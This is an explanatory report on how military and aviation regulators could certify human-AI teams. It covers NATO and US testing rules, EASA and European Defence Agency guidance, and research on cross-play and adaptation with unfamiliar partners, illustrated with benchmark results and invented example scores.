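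NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 adds very little on accountability in human-machine teaming. NATO mentions it once, among issues that "merit NATO's attention", alongside the supply of public training data and AI's energy use. The strategy sets no rule for who is responsible if an aircraft misreads a pilot's directive or an analyst passes on an AI assistant's mistake. It does aim for a recommended baseline of good practice in testing and certification, and for shared access to laboratories and test sites.

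NATO has made more progress with test sites than with the standard. Its innovation accelerator had 182 affiliated test centres in March 2024, and in March 2026 a range in Latvia began its first campaign to test and validate uncrewed systems. NATO also wants members to bring new technology into service within 24 months, partly by creating common "standards of approval". Such standards could allow members to share test results, so that a Dutch buyer could use evidence from Latvia. For a human-machine team, the buyer would also need to know who operated the system during the tests, because results from the maker's own operators might not hold for Dutch crews.

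NATO's research organisation is studying the human side separately. In January 2026 it released a report on how to balance human decision-making with increasingly autonomous systems, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The research does not bind member states, but a future standard could use it.

### The United States: typical users under realistic conditions

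In the United States, the approval route depends on what the AI system does. Weapons fall under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless an exemption applies.

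A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it generally does not need this senior review. The YFQ-44A would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses each target. How closely the aircraft and its pilot depend on each other does not affect the classification, so an aircraft that constantly has to coordinate with its pilot could avoid a review that a simple weapon picking its own targets would need.

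The directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. These requirements cover an important part of communication, but they apply only to weapons and not to systems such as AI assistants for analysts.

US federal law on operational testing provides the stronger basis for testing human-machine teams. It defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". A major programme must complete one before it can go beyond low-rate production. In December 2024 the Department of Defense added a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

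If the uncrewed aircraft goes through such a test, ordinary squadron pilots should have to direct it while flying their own fighters. The test could then reveal the overload that General Cropsey warned about. It would lead to a report on whether the equipment is effective and suitable, which acquisition officials use when they decide on full production. The law does not set how well a team has to perform, and a critical report does not by itself stop a programme. Only major programmes are legally required to delay production for such a test, and a software assistant may never be part of one.

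The Pentagon has since weakened the office that oversees these operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. His AI strategy of January 2026 then created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive the legal duty to test major programmes with typical users in mind, but it can apparently waive the requirements in the detailed AI manual, which are departmental policy.

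### Civil aviation: from assistance to collaboration

Civil aviation has long assessed crew and equipment together. Under CS 25.1302, a rule in the EU's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, the manufacturer has to show that trained flight crew can use the equipment to perform their tasks safely, both by itself and in combination with other equipment. The manufacturer can do this partly by analysis and partly by having pilots use the equipment in a simulator or an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether the evidence is enough.

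This rule was not written with learning systems in mind, and EASA has developed separate guidance for AI. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, classifies applications by how they share work with people:

- At level 1, AI assists people. It may improve the information they receive (1A) or support their choice of a decision or action (1B).
- At level 2A, people and AI cooperate. The AI system helps the user to reach the user's own goal and follows a task-sharing pattern that the designers set in advance.
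- At level 2B, they collaborate. They work towards a common goal, share an understanding of the situation, and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go.
- At level 3, the AI system is more autonomous and people have less control over it.

This classification is more useful to a certifier than the distinction between a tool and a teammate. An assistant that highlights relevant reports would be at level 1. An uncrewed aircraft that carries out its pilot's directives in a fixed way would be at level 2A. If it could also alert the pilot that the plan no longer works, propose another and take over part of the job, it would be at level 2B. A certifying body could ask for more evidence at each level. For example, it would not need to test partner adaptation at level 1A, but such tests would be central at level 2B.

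The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) covers the human side in much more detail, setting out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready for the system. Design teams tried the requirements on three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for an air traffic control tower. Early results suggest that the requirements work for designs at different levels of maturity and autonomy, and that design teams find them acceptable.

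That is encouraging for a teaming checklist, but three prototypes are a small sample, and acceptance by designers is a modest test. Stronger evidence would show that systems meeting more of the requirements also lead to fewer errors by pilots and controllers. A certifier would also have to decide which of the 165 requirements are mandatory, since a system could score well overall and still have one dangerous failure.

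### What military use adds

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) suggests EASA's objectives as a starting point for certifying AI built into military equipment. The white paper is advice to EU member states, which keep their own authority to approve systems. Its contributors came from defence ministries, universities and companies including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, whose products would have to meet any resulting rules.

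The white paper proposes six phases of testing and evaluation:

1. Define measurable objectives and requirements.
2. Acquire data and train the model.
3. Test in simulation or other controlled conditions.
4. Test in the field and in live exercises.
5. Use the results and feedback from operations to improve the system.
6. Validate the complete system before deployment.

It also lists 45 properties to assess, including generalisation and traceability but not partner adaptation. In this list, "consistency" means that data are free of contradictions, and "reliability" is closer to consistent behaviour.

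In the white paper, the European Defence Agency considers it impossible to verify a trained model without the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, because the model depends on that software. In an aircraft, for example, a change in how the software sharpens a camera image could alter what the model detects, even though the model is the same. The smallest thing worth certifying would then be the model together with this software.

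The white paper offers three criteria for teams. Observability means the person and the AI system can understand each other, for example by following what the other is doing. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's behaviour to some degree. Directability means each can influence what the other does, for example by delegating a task. All three apply in both directions, which makes them more demanding than most rules on human oversight. A pilot can usually redirect an uncrewed aircraft, but to meet the directability criterion, the aircraft must also be able to get the pilot to act, perhaps by requesting a decision before it runs short of fuel.

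The white paper adds 18 requirements for human factors. Interfaces should make clear who has control at every stage of a mission. Where a person is the main backup if the technology fails, designers should consider how that person would cope with fatigue, boredom and emergencies such as the loss of the communications link. People should train with the system individually and in teams. These are sensible subjects to test, but the requirements contain no thresholds, and the working group did not derive them through a formal process.

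The European Defence Agency says that teams are difficult to certify because people vary, tasks change, and testing every team in every operating context would take too much time. It therefore calls for computer models that predict how a team will perform, alongside simulations and trials with users. Such models could reduce the number of trials, but someone would first have to run trials with real pilots, including tired and overloaded ones, to show that the simulated pilots make the same mistakes.

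Military systems may also have to change much faster than civil ones. The white paper gives the example of an enemy that covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A fighter aircraft's AI system, trained to tell batteries from vegetation, may then miss them. The air force needs to retrain the model before the next mission, but has no time to repeat the full development and approval process. The white paper offers no ready solution, and calls for the approving authorities to help work out how to balance the safety of the system and its users against the needs of the mission.

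The British rules show how difficult that would be. JSP 936 requires projects to test both the old and new behaviour of a retrained system, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability it had before. It also requires them to involve users in these tests. A computer could check thousands of stored images overnight, but the pilots flying in the morning need to sleep and could not take part. They would have to fly with either the old version, which may miss the batteries, or the retrained one, whose new mistakes they have never seen.

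## Testing whether performance carries over to unfamiliar people and situations

An AI teammate usually trains with a limited set of partners, many of them simulated, and then has to work with unfamiliar people. A good score with its training partners is weak evidence that it will work well with new ones. The standard test pairs the system with partners it did not train with and measures how far performance drops.

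### How private conventions arise

Developers often train cooperating systems by self-play, in which copies of a program practise together and share one reward. The copies repeat whatever earns the reward, including signals that nobody else would understand.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, show that AI agents can work well with their training partners but fail with unfamiliar ones. In their cooking game, only one of two cooks can see the recipe. That cook can press a button to show it to the other, but loses points for doing so. Self-play favours private codes that lose fewer points, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler version of this kitchen, pairs averaged 154 points with their own training partners and minus 55 with cooks from other training runs. Cooks who did not share a code stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

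Agents can develop private conventions even without signals. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which four agents start in the same place and must each reach a different one of four destinations. All 24 ways of assigning the destinations are equally good. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs, which had settled on different assignments.

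An uncrewed aircraft could pick up a similar habit. While training with a simulated pilot, it might happen to dip a wing whenever it needs a decision. The simulated pilot would learn to respond, and the two would perform well together, but an F-22 pilot would not know what the dipped wing meant.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a stranger without practising together first. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in a strict sense, where the stranger is an agent trained separately by the same method. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may also be a person or an agent trained by a different method. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) gives the example of search-and-rescue robots from different organisations that have to cooperate on the spot. The robots differ in how cautiously they search and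 in whether they are better at sensing or at handling objects.

Certification is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because air forces do not train pilots with the aircraft's learning algorithm. It also needs a separate test of whether the system learns about its partner during the task.

### The cross-play test

A tester could run the test in five steps:

1. Choose held-out partners, meaning people or simulated agents that the system never met in training, and record which group each belongs to.
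2. Test the system with its own training partner to get the self-play score. If it can't do the job even then, the later steps will reveal little about coordination.
3. Run every pairing of system and held-out partner on the same set of missions.
4. Enter the average score for each pairing in a table, the cross-play matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each partner.
5. Subtract the mean cross-play score from the self-play score to get the gap.

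When researchers compare training methods, the matrix is usually square because each training run supplies both a row and a column. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, so the gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses eight training runs for each version of a method, which gives 8 diagonal cells and 56 others.

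Those 56 results are not independent, because each run appears in several pairings. In one version, three of the eight runs were noticeably weak, and at least one of the three takes part in 36 of the 56 pairings. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing when they estimate the uncertainty. Trials with pilots need the same care, because twenty sorties by one pilot are evidence about only that pilot.

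The gap can also mislead if the training partner was unusually difficult. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, split the controls of a simulated lunar lander, so that one partner worked the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained one type of AI system with partners that had human-like delays and limited perception. It scored 203 with new partners of that kind and 267 with other kinds, but all four types of AI system in the study did worst with the delayed partners. With the same partners, this type scored about the same as two of the other three. A certificate should therefore state the cross-play score as well as the gap.

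### Why the worst group matters

The following matrix gives invented scores out of 100 for two rival aircraft systems. Each of the four middle columns represents ten held-out pilots who direct the aircraft in a similar way.

| | Own training partner | Pilots who set a goal and leave it | Pilots who give step-by-step orders | Pilots who ask for frequent reports | Pilots who often change the plan | Mean cross-play score | Gap |
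|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 94 | 93 | 91 | 92 | 40 | 79 | 15 |
| System B | 84 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 74 | 77 | 7 |

System A has the higher mean score, but it fails with pilots who often change the plan. If only one pilot in twenty did so and the other groups were equally common, A's mean would rise to about 89 and its gap would shrink to about 5. Those pilots would still get a score of 40, possibly on missions where plans have to change.

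A scheme should therefore report the worst group's score and set a minimum for it. It should define the groups before the test, so that nobody can later merge a low-scoring group into a better one, and run enough trials in each group that a low score is unlikely to be due to chance. It should also report the lowest scores for individual partners, because the groups may not capture the differences that cause poor performance.

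Results from the cooperative card game Hanabi show that an average score can hide frequent failures. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited supply of hints. The highest score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Dizdarević and colleagues paired the language model DeepSeek-R1 with agents that imitate human players. Even when given a description of the players' conventions, the model averaged 9.9 points in the two-player game but had a median of zero, so it scored zero in at least half of its games.

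Partners can also differ in skill. In a trial with human players, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found that two AI systems did better overall than human experts when paired with strangers, but the human experts did clearly better when the stranger was also an expert. The groups were small and the margins of error large, so this is a warning more than a firm result. Still, a defence buyer whose users are all experts would care more about the results with expert partners than about the overall results.

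### Where test partners come from

Scripted agents follow hand-written rules. They are cheap and behave the same way every time, and the tester can see exactly which convention the system failed to follow. The Will-Hanabi bot, for example, plays by conventions that human Hanabi players use. A scripted pilot that cancels every third directive would be a good test for system A, but a few scripts will not cover the variety of real pilots.

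Trained populations offer more variety. Testers can take agents from different training runs, from early and late stages of training, or from several methods. However, these agents may differ from each other in ways that people do not, and may share habits that people lack. Simmons and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using delayed agents, which they compared with 20 people playing the lunar lander game alone. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the delayed agents were 4.1 units from the people and ordinary agents were 7.4. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 units apart.

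The delayed agents were therefore more human-like, but still easy to distinguish from people. They corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds on average, while people took 286. They also varied much less than people in how long they fired the main engine. A test with these agents as partners might not show how a system performs with an unusually slow or heavy-handed pilot.

Models fitted to human data copy what people did in the past. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs from more than 147,000 Hanabi games on a public website. They first trained models to predict the players' moves, then let the models improve through practice while keeping them close to human play. The finished two-player models' top choice matched the human's actual move 63% of the time. Developers can't download the models to test their own systems. Instead, they register their experiment in advance and get one evaluation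 of 1,000 games through a server, which makes it hard to tune a system to the test. A certifying body could use the same arrangement.

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the models still need to be tested in direct play with people. All the games also came from a community that shares one family of conventions. An air force would have a further problem, because it has few records of pilots directing uncrewed aircraft, and pilots may behave differently once the software changes.

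Testing an AI system with recruited people avoids the question of whether its partners are realistic, provided those people resemble the eventual users. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had 73 people from an online work platform each play a cooking game with six AI systems. That is enough to compare the systems in a game, but online workers do not represent fighter pilots well.

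A sensible scheme would use simulated partners to search widely for failures and then confirm the important results with people. This works only if the two kinds of test agree. Simmons and colleagues say that researchers rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with real people. They plan to check this by having 100 participants play with each of their four types of AI system.

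### The Australian role players

Air battle managers monitor the airspace and direct aircraft, and their training needs role players to act as the other people they talk to. In May 2026, Australia reported an experiment in which defence scientists worked with Macquarie University and the simulation company PLEXSYS to put AI agents into a training simulator as simulated partners. Participants could not tell the agents from human role players, according to the Department of Defence's *The training force of the future*.

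The researchers watched experienced operators work in simulated command centres and modelled the agents on how the operators communicated and made decisions. They used large language models to help the agents talk naturally with trainees. The department has since extended the work with a contract worth more than $3 million.

This is encouraging for anyone who needs simulated partners that speak and behave plausibly. A scheme could use similar agents to play the other crews in a trial, which would then need fewer people and be easier to repeat. But the department does not report how many people took part, any scores, or how it asked participants to tell agents from people. Trainees who are busy directing aircraft may not look hard for signs that a voice is artificial.

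According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), the experiment tested whether agents could imitate experts well enough to be realistic role players in training. An earlier project by Australian defence scientists and Macquarie University, described in DST's *Developing Responsive and Adaptive Artificial Agents for Team Training* (2019), also aimed to improve the training of human teams. Neither was designed to test whether an AI teammate that works well with simulated people also works well with real ones.

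An agent that can pass for a person may still be a bad test partner. The Australian researchers tuned their agents to resemble high-performing teams, so an AI teammate tested only with those agents might never be tested with behaviour like that of a confused, tired or inexperienced operator. To validate such agents for certification, testers would need to pair several AI teammates with both the agents and real operators, and check that the teammates that succeed with the agents also succeed with the operators, and that the same ones fail.

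### What the benchmarks measure

Zhang and colleagues counted more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each dish they deliver. The original version has five layouts, and both cooks can see everything. OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and gives some information to only one of them. In some of its layouts, the pair have to work out a code as they play.

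Scores on OvercookedV2 have risen sharply. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues reported best cross-play scores of 6 to 112 across six layouts. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported best scores of 137 to 218 in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave language models up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, and the finished programs played without further help from the models.

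Some of the success may come from knowledge that the language models share, which would make separate runs less independent than they seem. But memory of the benchmark is unlikely to fully explain the results, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also worked well together in two new ones.

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues compared several kinds of partner. This table gives some of their two-player results, out of 25.

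| Training method | Copies of itself | Other runs of the same method | Models fitted to human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random choices in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, which limits what an agent infers from its partner's past moves | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, given the players' conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
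| Self-play guided by a similar program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row is the most useful for a certifier. The score is almost the same in self-play as with partners from other runs of the same method, yet it drops by more than half with partners based on human games. Consistent results between training runs are necessary, as Chirra and colleagues point out, but they do not show that a system can work with anyone else. The last two rows suggest that giving the system the conventions people already share, such as pilots' standard radio phrases, is an easy remedy where such conventions exist. Chirra and colleagues caution that success in these simulated games is not evidence of safe or effective work with people in real settings.

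*ZSC-Eval* (2023) is a toolkit for choosing test partners and scoring how well a system works with them, and it has been applied to Overcooked and a football game. It generates candidate partners by rewarding different behaviours, then selects a set that calls for different responses. The score reflects how close the system comes to the best response to each partner. This helps when partners vary in ability, because 40 points with a very weak partner may be an excellent result. Its developers also ran an experiment with people to check that the toolkit's results agreed with human evaluation.

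Difficulty also varies between places. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that often lose sight of their partners, as a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft might. With 12 held-out partners, the paper's method scored 249 in an open layout, against 166 for the next best. In another layout, every method scored between 18 and 25, so an average over both would mostly reflect the open one.

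### Strange partners or strange situations?

The main criticism of the original Overcooked benchmark is that it doesn't distinguish poor coordination from failure to handle unfamiliar situations. For example, a system may fail when a new partner puts a plate somewhere unusual because it has never seen a plate there. It would fail in the same way if its usual partner had put the plate there.

Gessler and colleagues tested this by training ten agents in the usual way and ten that began their practice games from a wider range of situations. They collected these situations from games between different agents, but each agent still trained only with itself. In two of the five layouts there was hardly any gap to begin with. In the other three, the wider practice reduced it:

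| Layout | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap after practice in more situations |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

The OvercookedV2 paper concludes that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures in the original Overcooked benchmark. The evidence is strongest for the Forced Coordination layout. In Coordination Ring, practice in a wider range of situations raised the cross-play score from 96 to 198, but it remained well below the self-play score, partly because that rose too. The same kind of practice narrowed the gap far less in OvercookedV2, so the newer benchmark is a better test of coordination.

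When an AI system performs badly with an unfamiliar person, a certifier needs to know whether the person or the situation caused the problem, because the remedies differ. Suppose an AI-controlled aircraft does badly with a new pilot who flies much lower than the pilots in development. Testers could recreate the positions and speeds from those sorties and repeat the missions with a familiar pilot. If the aircraft still does badly, it probably needs more practice at low altitude. If it does well, the problem is more likely to be how it and the new pilot work together.

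### Changing one thing at a time

Zhang and colleagues use a two-by-two design to test the effects of new partners and new surroundings. Two agents have to meet at one of two goals, and both the partner and the goal positions can be familiar or new. All the methods did well when both were familiar. Ordinary self-play failed when the goals moved. Self-play across many environments could handle new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own method, which varied both in training. A test that changed only the goal positions would have missed this weakness with new partners.

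Military trials also need to vary how the adversary behaves. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an Australian Army journal article, notes that companies may develop machines as standalone systems, while armies need them to cooperate with teammates and compete with adversaries. Performance against adversaries needs a separate test because they try to make the system fail. For example, a machine that treats an enemy's movements as random will not recognise or counter a change of plan. A trial in which the enemy follows a fixed script would not expose this fault.

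The next table shows how a scheme could separate five factors for an uncrewed aircraft. The scores are again invented.

| Trial | What is new | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 92 |
| 2 | Pilots who had no part in development | 85 |
| 3 | Task: escorting a transport aircraft instead of attacking a ground target | 88 |
| 4 | Terrain: sea instead of desert | 90 |
| 5 | Equipment: a different radar | 89 |
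| 6 | Adversary: an enemy that uses decoys and changes its tactics | 80 |
| 7 | All five | 51 |

Trials 2 to 6 each change one thing, so testers can attribute the drop in score to that change. The new adversary causes the largest loss, 12 points. The five losses total 28 points, so if they simply added up, the score would be 64 when everything is new. The actual score is 51, which means that some of the changes make the effects of others worse. Perhaps new pilots take longer to notice that the aircraft is following a decoy.

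Trial 7 needs different pilots from trial 2, because the trial 2 pilots have already worked with the aircraft. If the trial 7 score is too low, testers can repeat the trial, making one factor familiar again each time. For the analyst's assistant, the factors could be new analysts, a new type of assessment, an unfamiliar region, a different search tool, and an opponent who plants false reports.

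## Testing adaptation to a new teammate during the work

An AI system trained with many kinds of partner often learns a single compromise style that works tolerably with most people. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) note in *NestRL* that such a system may even ignore its partner entirely. Evaluators cannot tell from a cross-play score whether a system is adapting to its partner or using the same style with everyone, so certification also needs tests that track performance over time, especially after one teammate replaces another.

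### How TALENTS adapts

Adaptive systems generally observe what the partner does, infer something about the partner, and then select or adjust their own behaviour. They differ mainly in what they infer.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a method that infers a partner's type of strategy. Its developers recorded games between simulated cooks in a version of Overcooked and trained a neural network to predict each cook's next actions. They used the network to sort styles of play into types, 11 in one kitchen. Then they trained the TALENTS agent with simulated partners of every type, telling it each partner's type.

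With a new partner, the agent has to work out the type for itself. It gives every type an equal weight at the start and repeats four steps throughout the game:

1. Act in the way that suits the type with the highest weight.
2. Predict the partner's next action under each type.
3. Compare the predictions with what the partner does, and reduce the weight of the types that predicted badly.
4. Take a fixed share of the total weight and spread it equally over all the types.

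Step 4 changes each type's weight to (1 − α)w + α/K, where w is the weight after step 3, α is the share and K is the number of types. TALENTS uses an α of 0.4, so with 11 types no weight can fall below 0.4/11, or about 3.6%. This lets a type with a low weight quickly regain the highest weight once it predicts well. Without step 4, a type that had predicted badly for 1,200 time steps might need about as many good predictions to catch up.

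The developers tested this by giving the agent a new simulated partner with different preferences halfway through a game of 2,400 time steps. A version of TALENTS without step 4 failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the two versions differed in nothing else. With a suitable α, the prediction errors are also mathematically guaranteed to stay close to those of the best sequence of types with a limited number of changes. This guarantee covers predictions of the partner's actions, not the number of dishes the team delivers.

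In a separate experiment, 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS and one with each of two rival agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either rival (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the rival that had learned a single style for all partners. However, nobody replaced the human player during a game, so the experiment did not measure recovery. The rivals were also trained differently from TALENTS, so adaptation may not explain the whole advantage.

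With simulated partners, TALENTS scored 842 in an open kitchen, against 470 for the single-style agent. But in a kitchen with a strict division of work, it scored 57, below the single-style agent's 79. The developers acknowledge that TALENTS can only truly generalise to partners who behave like those in its training data.

### Inferring abilities and intentions

A partner who never does something may be unable to do it or may prefer not to. For example, a pilot who always leaves the low-level route to the uncrewed aircraft might dislike flying low or might lack the right radar. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes a method that represents a partner as a list of yes/no capabilities. After each task, the agent generates 500 possible lists, simulates how the team would have behaved under each, and keeps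 the lists whose simulations resemble what happened.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the agent's estimates of what its partner could do were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The estimates also improved in a cooking game, and the agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs. But two of the three types of partner still had to correct the agent about as often as before. Several plans were possible, and the agent could not tell from its partner's capabilities which one the partner would choose. A certifier should therefore measure the team's results as well as the accuracy of the estimates.

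People were harder to assess. Tisnikar and colleagues applied two versions of the method to 225 recorded games played by 15 people, whose capabilities the game had restricted. The better version got between 27% and 39% of the capabilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. In one set of games, the players could not handle any of the three vegetables but had the other seven capabilities. The method's error there was 29%, while assuming that the players could do everything would have given 30%.

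Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a system that instead infers the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion. It contains several specialists, each trained with partners who play in a similar way, and switches to the one that best fits the inferred intentions. With simulated partners not used in training, it matched or beat a single-style agent in six of seven kitchens. But it must pick its first specialist at random because it has not yet seen the partner do anything, so a certifier should examine the first minutes separately.

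### When learning from context fails

Some systems adapt to a partner by reading a record of their recent games together, without any change to the model's parameters. This is called learning from context. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, using a benchmark called ICRL4AHT. They trained models on games with 80 simulated teammates, then paired the models with four families of scripted cooks for 100 games at a time.

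In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. Scores hardly rose over the 100 games, and larger models and longer records did not change the overall result. Most of the points came from a family of cooks that could finish dishes by themselves and scored about 40 in most kitchens, even with the random agent. A certifier should also compare the system under test with a random agent, because a capable pilot can get good team results even when the AI aircraft contributes nothing.

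*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. Its model adapted to new partners within a few games and also coped with sudden changes of partner. One likely reason is that the same method generated its training and test partners, whereas Jing and colleagues deliberately tested with a different kind of partner. A certificate that a system "adapts to new teammates" would need to specify how different those teammates were from its training partners.

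### Four measures of a handover

A scheme could use four measures to describe what happens when a teammate changes:

- The score at first contact is the result of the first task with the new teammate.
- The time to recover is how long the score takes to return to within a set margin of the best achievable score and stay there.
- The total loss is the sum of the gaps between the best achievable score and the actual scores.
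- The lowest performance is the worst score between the change and the recovery.

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence analyst hands over to a colleague during a crisis. The first analyst wanted short drafts with the sources at the top, and the second wants competing explanations first. Graders mark each finished assessment out of 100. An assistant set up in advance for the second analyst would score 84, which serves as the best achievable score. The table compares invented scores for an adaptive assistant and a fixed one.

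| Assessment after the handover | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive assistant | 52 | 47 | 60 | 71 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| Fixed assistant | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both assistants average about 70. The adaptive one scores 52 at first contact and falls to 47 when it wrongly guesses what the new analyst wants. It recovers at the fifth assessment, if recovery means two scores in a row within five points of 84. The fixed assistant doesn't recover by that definition, although its score never falls below 70. The total loss is 111 points for the adaptive assistant and 112 for the fixed one.

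The better choice depends on how often analysts change. After four assessments, the adaptive assistant has lost 106 points and the fixed one 56, so an agency with frequent handovers would do better with the fixed assistant. An agency that keeps the same analyst and assistant together for long periods would prefer the adaptive one, provided that it could tolerate a score of 47 during a crisis. A certification scheme should set a minimum acceptable score, because a good average or a fast recovery does not make up for an hour of very poor performance.

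The best achievable score is easier to find for simulated partners than for real people. For each held-out partner, Ni and colleagues use the score of the agent that trained with it as an upper bound. For a real analyst, testers could use the highest score that any assistant reached after long practice with that person, but this is only an estimate, so the total loss calculated from it is also an estimate.

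### Teams that change size

Teammates may also join without replacing anyone, or leave without being replaced. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study teams in which both the number and the type of unfamiliar teammates vary. They use a simple game to show that software ideal for one machine may be a poor choice for two. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. One player is a stranger who chooses 1 a third of the time. If the other two are machines running identical copies of software designed for a single player, the team wins at most four times in nine. If one machine always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins two times in three.

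A pilot with two uncrewed aircraft could have the same problem. Each aircraft might adapt sensibly to the pilot, but both might then cover the same side. Testers should use as many aircraft as the certificate allows one pilot to direct.

In that work, the team stays the same throughout each game. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) allows robots to join or leave during a pursuit. It also runs trials with a constant team size to isolate the effect of these changes. In a simulation in *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026), five bodies carry a table, one walks away, and the other four set it down about ten seconds later. The controller had trained only with teams that stayed together. The result is promising, but a certifier would need many such departures to estimate how often the team drops the table.

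### When the person adapts too

People also learn a machine's habits and work around them. If both sides adjust at once, they may never settle on one way of working. An analyst might start putting sources first to match the assistant, while the assistant switches to conclusions first to match the analyst. To address this, Biswas and colleagues first train simulated partners to adapt to fixed agents, then freeze those partners' learning and train the final agent with them. In a study with 25 people, the final agent achieved higher task success than the agents it was compared with, and people found it more responsive.

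People can keep adjusting to an AI teammate for weeks. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams for five weeks as each worked with one of two kinds of AI teammate. The students adapted to its role immediately, but their opinions of it kept changing. Teams with a "supportive" agent at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did and later rated it higher, a reversal that a one-day trial would have missed. The study does not show whether the agent's support caused the improvement or the teams learned to cope with the agent's limitations.

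Testers can isolate the machine's adjustment by pairing it with a partner that does not change, as Jing and colleagues did. They measured "adaptation gain", the average score in the last 20 games minus the average in the first 20. To isolate the human's adjustment, testers can turn off the machine's adaptation and measure how much people still improve.

A third test removes the machine's memory of its teammate after the pair have practised. Suppose an analyst and an assistant score 58 together at first and 82 after a month. The testers then replace the assistant with a fresh copy, without telling the analyst, and the score drops to 70. The analyst's learning would account for roughly 12 of the 24 points gained, and the assistant's memory of that analyst for the other 12. Testers would need to repeat this with many analysts and give some of them their own assistant back, because the interruption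 alone might lower the score.

### How much learning a certificate can allow

A certificate describes the system that the testers examined, so it may no longer be accurate a month later if the system keeps learning. A scheme could address this by permitting one of three forms of adaptation.

The strictest option is a frozen model that adapts only within a session and then clears its memory. TALENTS could work this way, since its trained networks stay fixed and only the weights on the partner types change during a game. Every session starts from the state that the testers examined, so their results remain relevant. The drawback is that the system has to adapt to its partner again each session and might repeat part of the 111-point loss each time.

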